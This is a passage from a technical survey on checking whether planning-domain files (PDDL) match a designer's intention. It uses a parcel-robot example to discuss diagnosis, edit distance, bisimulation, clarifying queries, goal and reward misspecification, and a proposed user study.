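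The diagnosis in D3WA+ should be more useful to a reviewer than to the person who wrote the file, who would have some idea where to start reading anyway. Language models can also supply explanations of their own. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher regard a repair as an explanation, because it shows why a plan fails by pointing to a change that would have made it work. They also prompt the language model to give a reason for each edit. These reasons are easy to read, but unlike the proven conflicts in Lin and colleagues' program, they are only arguments and may be wrong.

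The argument may be right in general but wrong for the task. Suppose the parcel robot's door has a latch that opens by hand from side A, and the robot needs the key only on the way back. If the unlock action doesn't require a key, a language model may well add have-key as a precondition. Its justification, that locked doors usually need keys, would be true, but the edit would make a correct file wrong. General knowledge helps less when the designer's intention is more unusual. Caglar and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to fit a language model's predictions to a particular task or user.

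User studies could test how well people review such files. Caglar and colleagues left these studies to later work, and Oswald and colleagues plan to run them with non-experts. Both groups' existing experiments, like those of Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, measure how good the language models' edits and drafts are, but not whether a designer would accept the good ones and reject the bad ones.

### A file that works but means something else

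The hardest case for a reviewer is a file that parses and produces plans but has the wrong meaning. Suppose the parcel designer's description contains the sentence "The robot needs the key to get through the door." A language model could reasonably make have-key a precondition of move instead of unlock. The planner might then return pick-key, unlock, load, move, drop, which is the plan the designer hoped for. But in this model the robot can unlock the door without the key and needs the key only to drive through. If a later task only requires the door to be open, the robot will open it without the key.

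The table shows what the explanations and checks from the earlier sections would reveal about this file.

| Explanation or check | Result |
|---|---|
| Smallest failing model, missing landmark | None, because the model has a plan |
| Running the five-step plan | The plan works |
| Listing the facts after each step of that plan | Same list as in the intended model |
| Forbidding each action in turn | Every action is necessary, as in the intended model |
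| Causal links | The key goes from pick-key to move, and unlock needs only at-A |
| Testing whether one action can wait until after another | 13 orders work instead of 12, and in the extra one the robot unlocks the door before it picks up the key |
| Negative plan: unlock, pick-key, load, move, drop | The plan works although it should fail |

Action landmarks would not help either, since every plan contains all five actions. The negative plan exposes the fault, but the designer has to think of it first and has little reason to do so after receiving the expected plan.

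That leaves the causal links and the test of orders, which a tool can produce without being asked. The links take almost no time to compute for a plan the designer already has, and they show what each step relies on, but the designer still has to notice that the key is linked to the wrong action. The test of orders is slower, but it produces a statement about behaviour, such as "The robot can unlock the door before it has the key", which a designer can reject without knowing any PDDL.

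With 50 actions, the list of possible orders would be far too long to read. A language model could go through it first and mark the orders that seem odd, using the same general knowledge that helps it rank edits. Marking a harmless order would do less harm than proposing a wrong edit, because the designer would lose only a few seconds, whereas a wrong edit stays in the file if the designer accepts it. The language model may also overlook an order that matters, so a list with no marks would not prove that the file is correct.

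## Judging whether the written model matches the intention

Nobody can check directly that Π(M) = Π(M^H), because the designer has judged only a few of the plans in the intended set. Only indirect checks are available, and a written model can pass several of them and still be wrong.

### From a file that parses to a file that is right

The roughest check is how far the model has come. Bercher and colleagues use a scale that McCluskey and Porteous proposed in 1997:

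| Level | Requirement | Parcel example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Covers some of the task but is not yet correct PDDL | Notes on the five actions |
| Compilable | Correct PDDL, but without the full behaviour | Unlock has no effect, so no plan exists |
| Runnable | A planner can solve at least some of the intended problems | Unlock opens the door without a key |
| Proven | Meets the application's requirements and is ready for use | The intended model |

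A parser can confirm that a file compiles and a planner can confirm that it runs, but no program can confirm that it matches the designer's intention. *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for language models that turn descriptions into PDDL, makes the same distinction. One of its error types is a file that a planner can solve but that encodes a different problem from the one described.

Bercher and colleagues list accuracy, consistency, completeness, adequacy and operationality as the five properties of a proven model, crediting the list to McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2017), in *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning*. In everyday terms, a model is accurate if what it contains is true of the task, and complete if it leaves out nothing that matters. For example, a parcel model is incomplete if its unlock action needs no key, and inaccurate if its load action needs the key. These words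 help a designer describe a fault, but applying them means comparing the file with the task, and it is uncertain how well the designer understands that comparison.

Organisers of a modelling competition have also counted predicates and their arguments. These counts give some indication of how tidy a model is, but little of whether it is right. *On Comparing Planning Domain Models* (Shoeeb and McCluskey, 2011) adds that one domain can have many encodings, and that the best one depends partly on the application.

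### Counting the differences between two files

A program can count the changes that turn one model into another. Chrpa and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Planning Domain Models Using Answer Set Programming*, represent each model as a directed graph and compute an edit distance between the graphs.

The trouble is that distance and damage are different things. Each of these parcel models is one edit away from the intended one:

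- Drop also requires door-open, which changes no plan for the original task.
- Unlock does not require have-key, so the robot opens a locked door without a key.
- Unlock does not add door-open, so no plan exists.

Measuring edit distance also requires a correct file to compare against. Researchers who plant errors in a correct domain have the original, but a designer usually has only earlier versions of the file being judged.

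### Comparing what two models allow

Comparing behaviour avoids the first of these problems. A program can run the two models side by side, each from its own initial state, and apply the same action to both. It checks for an action that only one model allows, or a pair of states where only one model has reached the goal. If it finds neither, it continues from the new pair of states until no new pairs appear.

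In the file where move needs the key and unlock does not, the written model allows unlock at the start and the intended model forbids it, so the comparison ends at once. *Theory Alignment via a Classical Encoding of Regular Bisimulation* describes a way to merge two PDDL models into one, which turns the comparison into a planning problem. A bisimulation is a correspondence between the states of two systems in which matching states allow the same actions, and those actions lead to matching states. Bisimulation is slightly stricter than equal plan sets, since the models must also agree on action sequences that never reach the goal.

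Checking whether the written model matches the intention can take a lot of computation. The plans of a classical planning problem form a regular language, and Bercher and colleagues point out that checking whether one regular language contains another is PSPACE-complete in general. For hierarchical models, some comparisons are undecidable, meaning no program can answer them in every case.

### Two parcel models that agree until the task changes

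Even a perfect comparison on one problem can miss a fault. Suppose the designer wants to use the parcel model for other tasks, including some in which the key is missing. The intended model gets a seventh fact, key-exists, which pick-key requires and no action changes. The designer adds key-exists to the starting state but forgets to make it a precondition of pick-key. The designer also mistakenly makes have-key a precondition of drop.

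On the original task the two models have exactly the same plans. The key exists, so the forgotten precondition would never have blocked anything. The robot can reach B only through a door it has opened with the key, and no action takes the key away, so it always has the key when it drops the parcel. A side-by-side run would go through nine pairs of states and find no difference. On other tasks the models come apart:

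| Starting state | Intended model | Written model |
|---|---|---|
| Robot at A, key exists | Three five-step plans, plus longer ones | The same plans |
| Robot at A, no key | No plan | The robot picks up a key that isn't there and delivers the parcel |
| Robot at B with the parcel, no key in hand | Drop | No plan |

In *D-VAL*, Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021) present a tool that checks whether two domain models can solve the same set of problems for any set of objects. They prove that the method is sound and complete, and it took less than 43 seconds on every domain they examined. A designer who has reorganised a working file could use it to confirm that the new version can still solve the same problems. The tool can't check a new file against the designer's intention, because it needs a second file to compare and the intention hasn't been written as one.

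A designer with only one file can still vary the task. Removing key-exists from the starting state produces a plan that the designer will immediately reject, and starting the robot at B with the parcel produces a failure, although a single step should be enough. A tool could generate such variations by removing starting facts one at a time and placing the robot in each location, but the designer would still have to judge the results.

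### Plans held back from the repair

The designer can't test a repair on the plans that prompted it, and should hold back some others for testing. For instance, holding back the plan "pick-key, load, move, drop" would have exposed the error in the repair that makes picking up the key open the door.

When a held-back plan exposes a fault, the designer will naturally add it to the requirements for the next repair, so it is no longer an independent test. Each round therefore uses up test plans, and a designer who can think of only three may soon run out.

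A clean result from a few test plans is weak evidence that a model is correct. If a model gives the wrong answer on a share p of cases, it passes n randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that is wrong in a quarter of all cases has about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten tests. If it is wrong in one case out of twenty, it takes 59 tests to bring the chance of a clean pass below 5 per cent. These figures are optimistic because designers test the cases they have thought of rather than a random sample, and the fault is often in a case they overlooked.

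### Choosing among repairs that pass every test

After one positive and two negative plans, the parcel designer still had four possible repairs. Each makes unlock open the door, but they differ in which action requires the key: unlock, load, move or drop. All four take two edits, so choosing the repair with the fewest edits doesn't settle which is right. A language model could rank them by plausibility, but the ranking might be wrong.

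The remaining option is to ask the designer a question that splits the candidate repairs as evenly as possible, so that either answer rules out many of them. The table shows which orders of actions each repair allows, with the column naming the action that requires the key.

| Order of actions | Unlock | Load | Move | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlock, pick-key, load, move, drop | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
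| load, pick-key, unlock, move, drop | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| unlock, load, pick-key, move, drop | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |

The last row splits the candidates in half. In English, the question is: "The robot unlocks the door and loads the parcel, and only then picks up the key. Should this be possible?" The parcel designer says no, which leaves the unlock and load candidates. The next question is whether the robot may unlock the door before picking up the key. The designer says no again, which leaves only the intended repair. The designer can answer both questions without reading any PDDL.

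If the designer answered yes to the opening question, move and drop would remain, and no plan for this task can distinguish between them. The robot can pick up the key only at A and can't return there, so in both models it has to take the key before it leaves. The tool needs a different task, such as one whose only goal is to reach B. The question for the designer would then be, "Once the door is open, may the robot drive through without the key?"

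Plausibility and questions work well together. Let p be the estimated probability that the designer answers yes. The information that the answer provides, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is greatest when p = ½. Suppose a language model gives the repairs for unlock, move, load and drop probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. Asking about the order in the top row of the table now provides 0.88 bits, against 0.81 for the bottom row. The tool should therefore begin by asking whether the robot may unlock the door before it has the key. If the estimates are sound, it will need 1.4 questions on average instead of 2.

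A 2021 method by Verma, Marpally and Srivastava uses the same principle. As Hwang and Won (2026) describe it in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, it keeps a set of possible action models and generates queries that distinguish them. All such questions can only eliminate candidates, so if the right repair is not on the list, the answers lead to a wrong one. The designer should be able to reply "it depends" or "I hadn't decided", and the tool should treat frequent replies of this kind as a sign that the right repair may be missing from its list.

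### Building the model through repeated checking

Lindsay and Petrick (2022), in *Incremental Domain Model Acquisition with a Human in the Loop*, make checking part of the whole modelling process. Their program starts with an empty model and works in episodes:

1. The expert chooses a problem.
2. The program builds a model that fits all the evidence so far and looks for a plan.
3. If it finds one, the expert says whether the plan works and, if not, where it fails.
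4. If there is no plan, or the plan fails, the expert supplies one, possibly with typing errors.

A failed plan provides evidence that the steps before the failure work in sequence, and that the sequence must not work when the failing step is added to the end. Because of the typing errors, the program uses the expert's own plans only as hints about which structures the model might need.

Lindsay and Petrick propose four measures of usability: how many plans the expert has to check, how many the expert has to supply, when the program first produces a valid plan, and when it last fails to produce one. They ran 1,000 trials of 250 episodes each on the Gripper domain with a simulated expert. On average the expert checked 3 plans that needed feedback and supplied 16. The first valid plan came in about the ninth episode and the last failure in about the nineteenth, though one unusual run had around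 100 failures.

In Logistics, a larger transport domain, searching through the possible models took too long to be practical. The Gripper results are encouraging, but each run drew its problems from the same five scenarios. A program that no longer fails on those scenarios may have learned the domain, or its model may be like the faulty parcel file, which works only until someone changes the initial state.

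### Keeping several repairs open while the system works

A program can keep every repair that fits the evidence and use later events to choose among them. Hwang and Won tested this on 24 simulated devices. Each device has two stages, each with a hidden rule for which settings of four switches it accepts. The controller starts with a wrong version of each rule and six observations, which several corrected rules may fit. For each job, it can try a route through both stages or pay for a backup that always works. It can also pay for a test.

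GPT-6 Astra wrote one repair for each of the 48 rules and got 16 exactly right. Over 1,536 separate jobs, a controller that relied on these repairs alone spent 9,227 units. A controller that gave the generated repair half the weight and spread the other half over all compatible repairs spent 9,030. Adding tests that used few units reduced this to 8,323. But when resetting and preparing the device before each test also counted toward the total, testing a device for a single job no longer saved anything.

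The results changed when each device worked through 64 jobs in a row and the controller learned from every one. Giving all compatible repairs equal weight, without tests, now resulted in a cost of 7,960. The controller that favoured the generated repair had a cost of 8,500 without tests and 8,069 with them. The tests helped on 11 devices and made results worse on 13. Hwang and Won describe the study as exploratory, and the devices are far simpler than a planning domain.

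Their records suggest why favouring one repair led to worse results. Without tests, the controller that favoured the generated repair used the backup in 741 jobs, while the controller with equal weights used it in 571. The first controller therefore collected fewer outcomes and disproved only 16 of the 32 wrong repairs, while the second disproved 30. The same thing can happen with a planning model that is too strict. If the file wrongly requires the key for loading, the planner will never propose loading first, so the robot's runs will never provide evidence that loading first is possible.

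Hwang and Won also have a rule for when to stop testing. A test is worthless if the same choice is best whatever its result. If a robot only ever delivers parcels from A, the designer need not decide whether move or drop requires the key, because both repairs produce the same plans. The question becomes worth asking when the robot gets a new task, and a tool that had kept both repairs could then ask the designer to choose.

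### A correct model with the wrong goal

All of these checks can pass even when the goal is wrong. If the parcel file has at-B as its goal, it may describe every action of the real robot and door correctly, but the robot will still arrive without the parcel. Watching the robot work would reveal no error in the actions, since each one has the effects specified in the file.

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) defines this fault for classical planning. Let G^H be the goal the user states and G* the one they actually have. The stated goal is misaligned if the robot can follow some sequence of actions to a state that contains G^H but not all of G*. In their example, a user asks for tea, and the robot makes it with the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

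Asking "Is that all you want?" would not help, because people leave out things that they can't imagine being otherwise, such as making the tea with water. The program asks about one fact at a time. To find the relevant facts, it takes a plan that the user has suggested and simulates it in the user's model of the robot. If S is the resulting state, then

G^H ⊆ G* ⊆ S.

Suppose the parcel designer states the goal at-B and suggests the five-step plan. The plan ends with at-B, have-key, door-open, have-parcel and delivered, so there are four facts the designer may have left out. The program estimates how likely each one is from the length of the suggested plan. If the designer only wanted the robot at B, three steps would have been enough, and the two extra steps need a reason. The program gives each fact f a weight proportional to

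e^(−β |C(π) − C(π_f)|),

where C(π) is the length of the suggested plan, C(π_f) is the length of the shortest plan that also achieves f, and β reflects how consistently people choose short plans. With β = 1, the weights are:

| Fact added to at-B | Shortest plan | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| delivered | 5 steps | 1 |
| have-parcel | 4 steps | 0.37 |
| have-key or door-open | 3 steps | 0.14 |

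Delivered correctly ranks first. But the program would generate no questions here, because the robot can achieve all four facts, which satisfies the designer whichever of them matter.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard problems. They hid one goal fact in each, removed some conditions from the simulated user's model, and let a program answer the method's questions. The method asked no questions in 13 of the problems. In Blocksworld, which had only three to eight candidate facts, it asked about most of them. Fewer questions are better for a person who wants tea, but a designer needs the written goal corrected, and a robot that delivers the parcel without asking leaves the goal in the file as at-B. A modelling tool should therefore ask about delivered even when it could avoid the question.

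### When no single objective is right

Many systems have a reward function instead of a goal. It assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) extend their account to reward functions in *Expectation Alignment*. They treat a reward function as a person's attempt to get the agent to meet certain expectations, each of which limits how often the agent visits a set of states. For example, "Never enter this room" sets that frequency to zero.

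A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the person thinks the robot might choose meets the expectations in the person's own model of the task. It is misspecified if, in the robot's actual model, at least one optimal policy violates an expectation. A reward can be both, for example when one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the person has them the wrong way round. Any reward that looks right to the person then sends the robot to the unsafe state, so no reward both looks right and works. There may therefore be no "true" reward for a program to recover, although the expectation, to end up safe, is the same in both models.

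The method works backwards from the stated reward. If the person expects an optimal policy, a state may be forbidden if no optimal policy in the person's model visits it, and may be a goal if every optimal policy in that model does. The program computes both lists with linear programming, then looks for a policy in the robot's model that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and reaches all the possible goals. If there is none, it asks the person about the states that make this impossible ("Do I need to avoid this one?") and searches again.

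On grid worlds of up to 144 cells, the program asked between 1 and 14 questions on average and finished in under four minutes. Its policies can't violate any of the person's expectations if its model of the person and the answers it receives are correct. A simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that infers the true reward from the stated one, violated between 1 and 6 expectations in a typical run. An earlier query method solved no instance within 30 minutes. A program supplied all the answers, and the test assumed full knowledge of the person's beliefs.

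Mechergui and Sreedharan leave out errors in writing the reward down, such as bugs in its code. Their account therefore fits a designer who misunderstands the robot and needs an explanation of it. The parcel designer understood the door but mistyped the unlock action, and so needs an explanation of the file instead.

### How to run a trial with designers

Sreedharan and colleagues named two causes of failure: a poor explanation, and a poor understanding of how needs and updates turn into a conversation. A trial of D3WA+ with designers would have to distinguish between them.

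Participants would receive a written account of what a chatbot should do and a model file with planted faults. Fixing the intention in advance is artificial, since real designers work theirs out as they go, but it gives the researchers a reference model for counting errors. The faults should include every kind a designer can make. If they were all missing effects, the study would favour diagnosis of unsolvable models, so some files should have missing preconditions, superfluous preconditions and wrong goals. At least one file should contain a fault that hides another.

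The study would deal with the confound by giving half the participants a short introduction to declarative modelling and the other half a thorough one. Everyone would then take a test without the tool, predicting which conversations a correct file allows. Within each half, some would work with the diagnosis and others with only the message "no solution found". If thorough training improves the results and the diagnosis doesn't, the obstacle was the style of modelling. If the diagnosis helps only people who did well on the prediction test, it works only for those who already understand the approach. A further group could receive proposed edits instead of explanations, which would show how often people accept a wrong edit.

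The researchers should record when each participant declares the file finished, then count the faults left and any new ones, because time alone rewards people who stop early. A file can still contain faults when the planner finds a plan, so the researchers should compare it with the reference model from several starting states to catch faults that a single task conceals. They should also compute the diagnoses beforehand and report the waiting time separately, since a wait of several minutes would otherwise count against the explanation.

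To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase from 50 to 75 per cent in the share of fully corrected files, a trial needs nearly 60 people who receive the diagnosis and as many who don't. Testing whether the benefit depends on training would take more people. Experienced dialogue designers are hard to recruit in such numbers, so a first trial might use programming students, with a small group of professionals as a check.

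In a second stage, participants could build a chatbot of their own, with no reference model. The researchers would save each finished model and return some weeks later with conversations that it allows and others that it rules out, including cases the designer never tried. The designer would judge whether each conversation should be allowed. Every judgment that contradicts the saved model would count as a remaining fault, unless the designer says they have since changed their mind.
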